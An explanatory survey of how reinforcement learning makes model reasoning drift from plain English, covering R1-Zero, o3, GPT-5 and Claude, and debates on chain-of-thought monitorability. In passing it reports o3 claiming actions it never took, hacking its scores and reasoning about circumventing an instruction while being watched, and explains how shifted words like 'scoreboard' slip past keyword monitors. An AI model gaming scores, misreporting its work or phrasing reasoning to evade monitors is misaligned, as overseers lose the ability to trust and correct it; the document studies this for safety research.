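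*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tried to make the score more accurate by retraining the reward model as the policy changed. Tuning the KL penalty helped ordinary training, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that a penalty only acted like stopping early. Correcting the reward model helped more and gave a better gold score for a given KL. The corrected method also measured its KL penalty from the previous round's policy instead of the original one, which let the policy move further from the starting model. Quality still improved, so in this setting the damage seems to have come more from errors in the score than from distance from the starting model.

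### Drift that earned almost nothing

In the best-documented case of repetitive text, it is unclear whether the repetition was a sign of exploitation. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, trained GPT-2 small, a pretrained model with 117 million parameters, to write 40-token texts. In one task, a text scored 1 if a classifier judged it positive and 0 otherwise. About 17% of GPT-2's texts scored 1 before this training. A model that wrote only texts scoring 1, in the same relative proportions as GPT-2, would have a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats from GPT-2.

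Plain REINFORCE reached a KL of 80 nats. All of its texts passed, but the share of distinct words within a text fell from 0.86 to 0.27. With a KL penalty, 98% of texts passed at a KL of 6 nats, and the share of distinct words was 0.85. Without the penalty, KL was 74 nats higher, but reward was only two percentage points higher.

The classifier was flawed, since it accepted heavily repetitive text as positive. But it gave no extra reward for repetition, because a readable compliment also earned the full score of 1. Most of the drift therefore looks like undirected movement toward text that the classifier failed to reject.

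A second task rewarded any text that contained the word "amazing". One output included "so amazing and amazing they so amazing for my gif", although a single "amazing" would have earned the full reward. The repetition had some use, because a policy that makes the word likely at every position is less likely to omit it. The unpenalized policy included the word every time, compared with 82% of the time for the penalized one.

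The training method mattered as well as the classifier. Korbak and colleagues also used the same classifier to train models to match a target distribution, which contained more positive text but was otherwise as close to GPT-2 as possible. These models stayed less than 2 nats from GPT-2 and kept their normal variety of words, though only about 60% of their texts passed. In the paper that compares KL penalties to Bayesian inference, Korbak and colleagues conclude more generally that text degenerates when models maximize reward without regard for the original distribution, but not when they match a target distribution. Because an unpenalized model would lose variety even under a perfect score, that loss alone doesn't show that the score was at fault.

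Stronger evidence of wandering comes from a method that undoes drift and then lets training continue. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, keep a running average of the model's weights during reinforcement learning. At intervals they replace the model with this average, which is less drifted, and set the average back to the original model. The reward stays the same throughout. They tested the method at three scales:

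| Model and measure of drift | Before | Ordinary training | With resets | Training score: ordinary / resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer translation model: English BLEU (higher is better) | 36.2 | 29.6 | 36.3 | German BLEU: 33.2 / 32.9 |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters: perplexity on film reviews (lower is better) | 32.45 | 33.45 | 33.32 | Sentiment: 0.596 / 0.611 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters: coding problems solved at the first try | 11.0% | 7.8% | 11.0% | Gain in reward: 0.81 / 0.96 |

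In the French-to-English-to-German game, resets restored all of the translation model's English and lowered its German score by 0.3 points, so the drift had added almost nothing to that score. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained to answer technical questions, using a reward model that predicted users' votes. Ordinary training reduced its success on coding problems by nearly a third. Resets prevented that loss and reached a slightly higher reward.

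The rows are hard to compare because only the first measures the language that a model writes. LLaMA's perplexity on human answers rose from 4.43 to 4.62, or about 0.04 nats per token, which is a small change and no sign of gibberish. The two larger models also had a KL penalty during ordinary training. In both the small model and the large one, reinforcement learning damaged something the score didn't measure, and most or all of the damage could be avoided with little loss of reward.

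Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute the drift to noisy optimization. In a further test on GPT-2, they changed only the value function, which estimates how much reward to expect at each token. A policy trained with a value function that kept learning reached the same reward as one trained with a frozen value function, and it drifted less. If drifting had raised the score, a better estimate of the score should not have reduced the drift.

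When Noukhovitch and colleagues trained translation agents using a recurrent network like the early ones, English BLEU fell by only 2.6 points, compared with about 15 in the original experiments. They suspect that the original experiments kept training after the German score had levelled off, which increased drift without improving performance. They also could not reproduce the success of seeded iterated learning, even after months of work with its inventors. In their experiments, it left both English and German worse than plain training did.

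### What changes when the score is hard to fool

Developers now train reasoning models largely on results that a program can check, such as a correct mathematical answer or code that passes its tests. This removes the kind of exploitation that ruined the summaries, because enthusiastic wording can't make a wrong answer correct. But the language can still drift, since a checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same reward to a clear derivation and an unreadable one.

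At the optimum, a KL penalty would preserve a base model's preference for readable derivations over equally rewarded unreadable ones. Without a penalty, the main remaining limit on drift is that the model has to be able to use its own reasoning. Training would then discourage text that confuses the model, because it leads to fewer correct answers, but not text that confuses only human readers. The drift should therefore change in kind, with sound answers following increasingly odd reasoning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned from automatically checked results, at least fits this description.

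The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made a similar observation about OpenAI's o3 in his 2025 Interconnects post *OpenAI's o3*, which divides over-optimization into three eras. In the first, agents exploited brittle simulations. For example, a simulated cheetah that was supposed to learn to run cartwheeled forward instead. In the second, models trained on human feedback exploited poor reward models and ended up repeating random tokens. He argues that the third, training on checkable rewards, makes models highly effective but even stranger. They get worse at language and at explaining themselves, though their results don't suffer.

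Calling this over-optimization stretches the term, which normally means that a score rises while the quality it stands for falls. In Lambert's account, o3's score stood mainly for completed tasks, and o3 got better at completing them. Its language got worse, but such a score never measured language, so the change is much closer to wandering.

o3's training may not have been so clean, though. Lambert suspects that OpenAI also used softer rewards at scale, such as grades from another language model, and a grader of that kind can be as exploitable as any other learned score. Checkers make mistakes too. The AI research lab Transluce found that o3 claimed to have taken actions it had never taken. Lambert's guess is that training sometimes accepted a fake tool call as a real one and so reinforced the habit. He also cites the evaluator METR's finding that o3 had a tendency to "hack" its scores.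 If he is right, exploitation survived the move to checkable rewards and now shows up in what models do more than in their choice of words. All of this is one observer's interpretation from outside OpenAI, and he expects that more complex training could fix the language.

A checkable reward could also produce odd text without a flawed score or aimless drift. An unusual abbreviation or a private shorthand might help the model reach more correct answers. Training would then reinforce the odd text because it was useful, and improving the score would not bring back ordinary English.

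## Have large, well-pretrained models drifted too?

Several large reasoning models have also drifted away from ordinary human writing during reinforcement learning. The early agents were small networks that knew little English to begin with. If that explained their drift, a model with hundreds of billions of parameters and trillions of tokens of pretraining should still write roughly as people do after reinforcement learning. The drift in large models appears mainly in the chain of thought, before the model answers, and ranges from some Chinese in the middle of an English solution to passages that nobody can follow.

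### R1-Zero and its two languages

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model using only reinforcement learning. The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any given token. The active parameters alone are about 13,000 times as many as the instructor network had in Jacob and colleagues' strategy game. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model first imitates worked solutions, because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could find.

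The training method, GRPO, compares 16 attempts by the model at the same question. A program checks the final answers, and a second rule rewards the model for putting its reasoning between the right tags. Each attempt's weight is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 have the right format, the correct ones get a weight of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. As in REINFORCE, the weight applies to every token, so a Chinese word in a correct English solution gets the same weight as the algebra around it.

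DeepSeek ran this training for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore pulled the model toward DeepSeek-V3-Base only for the first 400 steps. After that, it pulled toward more recent versions of the model, which could slow further movement but did not tie the model to the base.

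The resulting text was hard to read and occasionally mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. DeepSeek doesn't report how often this mixing happened. It attributes the mixing to the base model, which had learned several languages, mainly English and Chinese.

Mixing languages is a mild form of language drift. Many bilingual people switch languages mid-sentence, and other bilinguals follow them easily because the words keep their meanings. Mixing can also require little KL divergence from the base model. Suppose the base model would switch to Chinese at a certain point one time in a thousand. Making that switch certain takes about 7 nats, and the Chinese that follows adds very little, since the base model is likely to continue in Chinese once some has appeared. The silent teacher's odd behaviour required little KL for the same reason.

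The change in vocabulary that DeepSeek did count was toward a recognizably human way of writing. Three experts listed words that signal second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. One intermediate version interrupted an algebra problem to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Some of the rise probably reflects length, because responses grew throughout training and DeepSeek doubled the maximum length at step 8,200. Still, these are ordinary human words used with their usual meanings, and their increased use would add to the KL divergence from the base model just as the Chinese does.

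For R1, the model it built for general use, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. DeepSeek measured this reward's effect on performance only in a 7-billion-parameter model. That model's language consistency got steadily worse during training without the reward but held steady with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly.

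The comparison is close to the test for exploitation, and by that test the mixing gave roughly no benefit in mathematics and perhaps a small one in code. The small loss in code doesn't mean that Chinese helps with programming, since any added reward competes with the main one.

The 7-billion-parameter model is also evidence that a better start is not enough. It began to mix languages even though it had learned from the same readable, conversational examples of reasoning that DeepSeek used to start R1. R1's own reasoning was still sometimes chaotic after its first round of reinforcement learning, despite the consistency reward. DeepSeek removed chains of reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code before using the rest as training examples.

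### The dialect of o3

OpenAI has not disclosed o3's size, but people generally assume that it is a large, well-pretrained model. Its chain of thought drifted differently from R1-Zero's. It stayed mostly in English but repeatedly used a few particular words where they don't belong.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post about models that reason about graders and monitors, includes several excerpts from late in o3's capabilities training (reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks), before any safety training. In one of them, the model was told not to use code. It writes that "Myself as ChatGPT may circumvent that to guarantee accuracy" and that someone "can inspect vantage of conversation". The grammar is off and "vantage" has no obvious meaning here, but it is easy enough to follow the argument that code would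 help and that somebody might see it.

"Myself" is harder to interpret. In some passages it seems to refer to whatever is writing the private reasoning, as opposed to "ChatGPT", which answers the user. In others it reads like an awkward substitute for "I".

The text can get much worse than this, even on ordinary questions. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2026) reports that on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, o3 typically starts in "weird-but-still-legible o3-speak" and soon produces strings like "vantage parted illusions". Science questions don't involve overseers or rules to break, so alignment tests can't be the only trigger for the dialect.

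Schoen and colleagues found that words of this kind became more common as capabilities training went on. Their 2025 study of scheming in o3 was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception. A later recount showed the same increase for "autop", which o3 hardly used at the start of capabilities training and used a good deal by the end. The word can mean a grader, a test run or testing machinery in general. It may be short for AutoPrompt, a technique from 2020, but that is only a guess.

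o3's most degenerate passages, which repeat "disclaim" and "illusions" over and over, were far rarer at this stage than in the released model. Some of its worst text therefore seems to have appeared after capabilities training, and researchers disagree about why.

### Familiar words, new referents

Other changes in o3 are easy to miss. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" across successive checkpoints of the model on five tests, each of which puts the model in a fictional scenario. In one, the model plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where "scoreboard" might simply mean the tally of points.

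Early in capabilities training, the model rarely used these words. Later it used them more, and a growing share of the uses referred to whatever might be scoring or monitoring its output, rather than to anything in the story. The tests were the same at every checkpoint, so the change must have come from training.

Finding these words took extensive reading by hand. "Scoreboard" in a story about a game looks normal, so it is much harder to notice than "overshadow" in the middle of a chemistry problem. The words did become more frequent, so a word count could have flagged them, but someone had to read the passages to learn that their meaning had changed too.

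A stranger example is the word "Redwood", as in Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, the model sometimes correctly recognized that it was being evaluated but attributed the evaluation to organizations such as Redwood. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the word seems to cover nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, so the model may not have been mistaken about the source. On their five tests, o3's reasoning mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". The word also appeared beside invented-sounding names like "PharmaQualityBot", mostly where o3 was recalling similar tasks that may never have existed.

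This is a mild form of semantic drift. English speakers extended the meanings of Hoover and Xerox in much the same way, and "scoreboard" for a grader is a metaphor a person might have used. The executor in Jacob and colleagues' game went further when it took "swordman" to mean "spearman", since a reader who trusted the dictionary would have misunderstood the order. A reader who sees enough of o3's text can work out what the words refer to. The practical problem is for automatic monitors, because a filter that searched for "grader" or "evaluation" would miss a chain of thought about watchers and scoreboards.

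### GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex

METR also published extracts from GPT-5's reasoning, including one it labelled as cherry-picked. That extract mixes fragments such as "Now overshadow" and "Now sedation", with stray quotation marks where nouns should be, and sensible remarks about writing code and saving an improved model. The words "overshadow" and "illusions" also appear in o3's reasoning, but the quotation marks in place of words seem to be new.

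Counting o3 and GPT-5 as two separate cases is risky because they share vocabulary. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI built GPT-5 on o3 or trained it on o3's text, and either could have passed the dialect from o3 to GPT-5. A cherry-picked passage also can't show how often such text occurs, only that it does.

Apollo Research tested a later model, a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex, which is designed for long programming tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that tokens in a non-Latin script made up 0.55% of the model's reasoning, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. In 10,000 tokens of reasoning, that is 55 such tokens instead of one or two.

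Apollo reports that the foreign words often made sense in context, replacing an English word with one of the same meaning. They were more frequent when the reasoning had broken down into repetitive loops. The overall rate therefore includes both foreign words in working reasoning and those in reasoning that has gone wrong.

GPT-5.3-Codex mixes languages more like R1-Zero than like o3. It is a fairly independent case, since a different company from R1-Zero's trained it from a different base model. But the rate of mixing fell slightly from GPT-5 to the GPT-5.2 version before rising about 46-fold in GPT-5.3-Codex.

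They also measure only one kind of drift. GPT-5 scores very well on non-Latin tokens even though it wrote the fragments that METR published, because "overshadow" is in the Latin alphabet. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward has the same limitation. "Vantage parted illusions" would get the maximum score because every word is English.

### Gibberish from a badly configured server

The broadest evidence on legibility came from Jose's 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. For R1, Jose took 100 GPQA questions, removed the multiple-choice options to make them harder, and sampled three responses to each. GPT-4o then graded each chain of thought, giving higher scores to less legible text. R1 averaged 4.30, and 29.4% of its chains scored above 7. Some of the text was close to random tokens.

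Nostalgebraist had used R1 a lot and had rarely seen anything like this. Jose had reached the model through OpenRouter, which passes requests to companies that host open models, and those companies don't always set the models up correctly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with Novita as the host instead of Targon.

| R1 on GPQA without answer options | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (rerun) |
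|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Answers correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Answers partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Answers incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No chain of thought in the rerun scored above 5. GPT-4o gave three of them a 5 for convoluted chemical names and repetition, which are much milder problems than gibberish. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both companies ran R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision doesn't explain the gap.

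The accuracy figures suggest that Targon's server was the faulty one. It produced the gibberish and did worse than Novita's, but it should have done better if the gibberish had been an efficient private code. On the questions where Targon's chains were least legible, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Choosing the questions by Targon's worst text probably exaggerates that gap, but it doesn't affect the overall error rates in the table.

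Jose replied that the rerun was "pretty convincing" and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He added that the grader had inflated some scores by marking text as illegible when it was only hard to follow. He had also noticed that R1 wrote less gibberish when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model samples its next token, was low. DeepSeek lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 in the second round of R1's training because higher settings led to incoherent text. A model's apparent drift can therefore depend on the sampling temperature, which is separate from what the model learned.

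It is uncertain how many of the paper's results hold up. Jose thinks the results for Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ depend less on the server, though he isn't confident. The rerun did not cover R1-Zero, whose scores nostalgebraist also doubts. DeepSeek's own complaint about R1-Zero's readability still stands, but the claim that its reasoning often turns to nonsense now has much weaker support. Claude's lead over R1 in legibility also shrinks, because part of it came from differences between servers.

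Jose also tested whether models use the illegible text by having them answer from only the legible parts of their reasoning. Accuracy fell, which is some evidence that the illegible text helps them answer correctly. But a chain of thought with pieces missing is unusual input for a model, and the gaps alone could cause errors.

A second test avoided this by leaving the text intact. Jose sampled 100 responses to each of 100 questions and checked whether the more legible ones were more often correct. Legibility and correctness correlated very little across all the questions, although on individual questions they were correlated, sometimes positively and sometimes negatively.

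Jose and nostalgebraist agreed that they were discussing two separate claims. Illegible reasoning might be better than no reasoning and still be worse than a legible version of the same length. The removal test addresses the first claim and the rerun addresses the second, so their results don't contradict each other. Jose would find the first claim worrying enough if true, because a model would be benefiting from text that its monitors can't read. Nostalgebraist suspects that R1's gibberish didn't help even compared with no reasoning, but hasn't tested this.

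### Models from mid-2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes Mythos 5's reasoning text as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, with more jargon. The model was the most capable Anthropic had trained at the time. Specialists' working notes are also dense and full of jargon, so this may be a shift within human language rather than away from it.

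The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra on a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought. It can fall even if the chain of thought stays legible, because a model can write clear English and leave out the incriminating part.

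In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI reports that it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary, apparently unrelated text. Such hidden reasoning would be the most extreme form of semantic drift, as if the model wrote "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. OpenAI's findings about evasion come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring. The evidence so far points to a monitoring problem with Astra, and does little to support or weaken the case for language drift.

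### How severe is each case?

The table classifies each case by kind of drift and by how far the text has moved from what a patient reader could follow.

| Model | What changed | Kind of drift | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | English and Chinese in one chain; poor readability | Structural | Mild |
| R1 | Little, on a well-configured server | Structural | Slight |
| QwQ | Nonsense phrases, by Jose's account | Structural | Uncertain |
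| o3, grammar and favourite words | "Vantage", "overshadow", "Myself" out of place | Structural, partly semantic | Mild to severe, sometimes within one answer |
| o3, words for oversight | "Watchers", "scoreboard", "Redwood" | Semantic | Mild |
| GPT-5 | Fragments with words missing | Structural | Severe in METR's chosen extract; frequency unknown |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Words in other scripts | Structural | Mild |
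| Claude Mythos 5 | Denser text, more jargon | Perhaps neither | Mild at most |

This table refutes the small-model objection. R1-Zero and o3 are far larger than the models of 2017, and both drifted. R1-Zero's language mixing, o3's vocabulary and GPT-5.3-Codex's foreign words remain as evidence even if we exclude everything that depends on a doubtful server or a hand-picked extract.

The weak-start objection holds up better, although it needs restating. None of these models lost its command of English the way the translation agents did. They kept writing ordinary answers for users, often directly after a chain of thought that users would not have accepted. The drift was in their long private reasoning, and pretraining may have prepared them rather badly for that kind of writing. People publish finished proofs and tidy explanations, but seldom 30,000 tokens of unedited working on one hard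 problem. A base model could therefore have a very strong prior over published prose and a fairly weak one over long private reasoning, and reinforcement learning acts on the weaker prior here.

DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter experiment counts somewhat against this, since the model had been trained on readable examples of private reasoning and still mixed languages. But the model was small, and the mixing was mild. Anyone with enough hardware could check more directly by computing the probability that DeepSeek-V3-Base assigns to each token in R1-Zero's chains of thought, since the weights of both models are public.

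## Did reinforcement learning cause the drift in large models?

Reinforcement learning on checkable results is only one of several kinds of training a reasoning model goes through before release. If the odd wording came from another stage, it is poor evidence of how far optimization can move a model from its prior. Researchers have suggested five main causes for the wording.

| Possible cause | What we should then see |
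|---|---|
| Outcome rewards with no pressure on wording | Drift grows during reinforcement learning at any company, unless something holds the wording in place |
| A poor starting point for reasoning text | Readable examples before reinforcement learning prevent most of the drift |
| Safety training applied to the chain of thought | The odd text appears after capabilities training has ended |
| Length penalties, which deduct reward for each token | Text gets terser, and the odd forms take fewer tokens than ordinary ones |
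| Inheritance from an older model's reasoning | The odd words are present when reinforcement learning begins, and they match the older model's |

A model can inherit drift during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that often uses earlier models' reasoning as data. The causes can also combine. For example, a length penalty works through reinforcement learning, and a model can inherit a habit its predecessor picked up from safety training.

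### How odd text could be reinforced

Even if reinforcement learning caused the odd text, the text may not be useful to the model. The blogger 1a3orn (2025) lists six possible explanations in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*. The most worrying is that the model develops a new and better language. A word such as "watchers" takes on a special sense, other words follow, and because this helps the model get more answers right, it comes to reason in a way that outsiders can't read. If this explanation is right, removing the odd words should greatly reduce accuracy, and their frequencies should follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, a pattern in human languages in which a few words are very common and most are rare.

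Odd text could instead be a spandrel, a term from evolutionary biology for a by-product with no function of its own. 1a3orn compares it to an athlete who wins some important games in red socks and then keeps wearing them to important games. If a model happens to repeat a word after good reasoning, training makes both the reasoning and the repetition more likely. If the repetition is a spandrel, removing it should do little or no harm to the model's performance.

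Filler might also help without encoding any reasoning, by pushing a stale line of thought further back in the text. In one passage o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane", and then returns to the task. If this explanation is right, odd words should appear in long runs, and models with tools should produce fewer of them, since using a tool also breaks up repetitive reasoning.

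The remaining possibilities are random drift, a clash between two learned habits, and deliberate concealment. If the drift were random, holding a model to English would have no downside, but 1a3orn thinks it has some. A clash of habits should show up mainly on unfamiliar kinds of questions. 1a3orn finds concealment the least credible, partly because o3 used "marinade" slightly more often on science questions than on alignment tests.

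Jose, who wrote the paper on illegible reasoning discussed in the previous section, favours a version of the spandrel idea in the comments. He thinks the odd tokens carry no reasoning themselves but the model has come to rely on them a little, and Schoen agrees. Schoen also quotes a remark in Meta's report on one of its coding models that gibberish usually lowers reward and becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning, but can increase later if some successful rollouts happen to contain it. The spandrel explanation would predict this pattern, and the observation comes from a company with no connection to o3.

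### Shorthand that saves no tokens

1a3orn later analyzed DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning on logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals. DeepSeek had trained the model with a length penalty and a language-consistency reward. Early in each chain of thought, the model wrote fairly complete sentences. Later it dropped verbs such as "is" and "are", left out spaces after commas, and occasionally put a Chinese word in an English sentence. Readers could easily take this for the start of a compressed private language.

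But the abbreviations didn't reduce the number of tokens, which is what a length penalty normally counts. When V3.2 shortened the animals' names, "Dg" and "Fs" took two tokens each, while "Dog" and "Fish" take one. "Ct" and "Bd" took one each, the same as "Cat" and "Bird". One abbreviated passage came to 92 tokens, but only 89 when 1a3orn wrote the words out in full. People do save effort by leaving out letters, so human notes are a more likely source of the abbreviations than a length penalty.

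The Chinese words are even stronger evidence because a few look like human typing errors. Most fit the context, such as 至少 ("at least"), but V3.2 occasionally writes a word that only sounds like the right one. In one example it wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("don't know either"). The last characters, 到 and 道, are both pronounced *dào*, and someone typing Chinese by sound on a pinyin keyboard can easily pick the wrong one. The model doesn't use a keyboard, so it presumably learned the mistake from text that people typed, and it is hard to see why a reward for correct answers would have produced it.

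If 1a3orn is right, V3.2's late reasoning looks strange next to a published proof but would look ordinary in someone's rough notes. Reinforcement learning would then have made an existing human style more common, which is closer to sharpening a prior than to escaping one. The length penalty may still have contributed, since rough notes are generally shorter than essays. Dropping verbs saves tokens, and the useless abbreviations could have come along with the style.

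This evidence is limited because the examples are hand-picked and the language-consistency reward discouraged mixed language throughout, so V3.2 doesn't show what training without such a reward would do. 1a3orn read hundreds of chains of thought from various open-weight models and found the same human shorthand, but considers the early OpenAI models strange in a different way. Reasoning with a human origin can still be unreadable. Schoen compares o3's reasoning before safety training to his own phone notes, which he thinks nobody else could read.

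### o3 before and after safety training

Schoen had seen o3's reasoning from several stages of training. OpenAI's safety training included supervised fine-tuning applied directly to the chain of thought, and Schoen concludes that this was largely responsible for the long runs of "disclaim" and "illusions", which were rare before it. He had previously blamed capabilities training for all of the degradation. This surprised him because he had thought OpenAI believed its safety training didn't much affect legibility.

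The result is odd because developers usually train a model to imitate examples to keep its text readable, and no one has published an explanation of what went wrong. The comparison also isn't controlled. OpenAI released only a few chains of thought from before safety training, and the two versions of o3 may differ in other ways. But if Schoen is right, o3's most famous gibberish is not evidence that outcome-based reinforcement learning overpowers a pretrained prior.

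OpenAI tracked shifts in the meaning of words like "scoreboard" that happened before any safety training. The timing suggests that reinforcement learning was responsible, but it doesn't show whether the shifts came from the outcome reward, a length penalty, or chance.

### Is drift the default?

In 2026 Schoen debated what these cases have in common with nostalgebraist and 1a3orn. Schoen thinks that outcome-based training changes the meanings of words unless developers act to prevent it, and that length penalties also compress the language. He doesn't claim that models invent a wholly new language or that endless repetition is normal. He also thinks that remedies that need few resources probably exist.

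Nostalgebraist thinks the pressure to solve problems doesn't yet push models very strongly toward or away from legible reasoning, so the outcome depends on messy details of the training setup and the starting point. 1a3orn agrees, and adds that companies probably alternate between mid-training and reinforcement learning, which gives them several chances to set the style.

Nostalgebraist's main evidence is that reasoning from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and other models reads much more like ordinary English than o3's does. Some of these models are more capable than o3 or probably had far more reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning produced a dialect like o3's by default, some other company should have ended up with one by using a simple training recipe and not caring about wording. R1-Zero's training came close to that recipe, and nostalgebraist remembers its reasoning as much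 more legible than o3's.

Schoen replied that outsiders don't know what pressure these companies put on their models' reasoning text. Legible reasoning from Gemini or Grok is therefore not evidence either way.

Nostalgebraist objected that Schoen's view then seemed compatible with any observation, since illegible reasoning would support it and legible reasoning would be attributed to the company's countermeasures. For example, Schoen had first cited R1 as an illegible model. When nostalgebraist answered that R1's reasoning was usually legible, Schoen pointed to the steps DeepSeek had taken to clean it up.

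The objection is fair for finished models with undisclosed training. But Schoen's view would be wrong if developers rewarded only outcomes, left the wording alone, and found that words kept their meanings from the first checkpoint to the last. He said he knew of no evidence for such a result. Nostalgebraist's view has a similar problem, since "messy details" could explain almost any result after the fact.

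They were also talking partly about different things. Nostalgebraist and 1a3orn judged legibility by reading, and o3's text does stand out to a reader. Schoen was mostly concerned with subtler changes, like the one in "scoreboard". Kimi's reasoning could contain a few of these and still strike most readers as plain English. 1a3orn wouldn't be surprised by that, but doesn't count it as a new language, since children can quickly invent bigger changes.

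1a3orn also disputed the number of cases, counting only Jose's paper and OpenAI's models as independent sources of evidence for really strange reasoning. 1a3orn guesses that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models partly on o3's reasoning, and so counts o3 and the GPT-5 models as one case. nostalgebraist's rerun has since weakened the evidence from Jose's paper.

### Why is Claude's reasoning so readable?

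Both sides cited Anthropic's models as evidence. Nostalgebraist understood that from Claude 4.5 onward, Anthropic had stopped rewarding reasoning text directly but still began training with supervised learning on earlier models' reasoning. If reinforcement learning made reasoning text illegible unless training penalized illegibility, the newer models should have been less legible than the older ones. They weren't, perhaps because the initial supervised learning had protected them.

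Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview complicates this argument. Because of a technical error, the code that calculates rewards had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases that code included preference models, which score text by how much people would like it. The affected tasks involved graphical computer use, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic doesn't know whether it changed Mythos Preview's reasoning significantly.

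Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier incidents of training against the chain of thought (CoT). One was a separate error in Opus 4.6 that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, near the end of training. The other involved Opus 4, when Anthropic seems not to have clearly decided whether to avoid such training.

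Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt doubts that these accidents are the main source of pressure. He thinks Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its answers, so training on the answers also changes how it reasons. The starting point was also subject to pressure. Anthropic says the chain of earlier models includes some that had an incentive to minimize harmful content in their reasoning.

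The evidence from Claude therefore doesn't settle the argument. Claude's reasoning may be readable because Anthropic's training put pressure on it, as Schoen thinks, or because later models started from readable examples and reinforcement learning didn't change that style. Both could be true if the pressure made earlier models' reasoning readable and later models kept that style under much less pressure. Schoen thought the disclosures should count heavily against the second explanation, but that seems too strong when nobody knows what effect the 8% had.

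OpenAI's recent models aren't a clean comparison either. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI found that graders had seen the chain of thought during some of those models' reinforcement learning too. This fits Schoen's suspicion that newer models in the GPT-5 line reasoned more neatly because training had put pressure on the text.

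Readable reasoning isn't necessarily more informative. A comment on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* cites a comparison in which o3 was more monitorable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reasoning is far more readable. Paraphrasing a model's reasoning tests more directly whether the exact wording matters. When Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, so it was not using its wording as a private code on those problems.

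### Who changed their mind

Schoen's change of mind about the repetition was probably the most important. Nostalgebraist agreed that reinforcement learning probably hadn't caused the repetition, but still found the earlier o3 less legible than any other model. 1a3orn had assumed that the published o3 excerpts were roughly the strangest in a thousand, but dropped that assumption after seeing how common the odd words were.

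In the comments on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, Jose accepted the rerun and added that Schoen's claims still hold up pretty well without his own paper. According to Schoen, Greenblatt at first rejected the idea that Anthropic's training puts significant pressure on Claude's reasoning but later accepted it.

On the main question nobody moved much. Schoen and nostalgebraist eventually agreed that it was no longer worth the effort to continue.

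### What a length penalty does to grammar

Outsiders can at least run small experiments in which they control the training. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) combines one such experiment with a survey of how current models write. For the survey, Clark and colleagues collected chats, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K2.5, and counted features known to slow human readers down. The survey covered the replies that users see, not the hidden reasoning.

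All nine models used rare word sequences more often than people do, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one ("this asymmetry bites"). To test whether the subject matter was responsible, Clark and colleagues translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but replaces unusual phrasing with common phrasing. Many of the difficult features became rarer, so the models had been using them where simpler alternatives were available.

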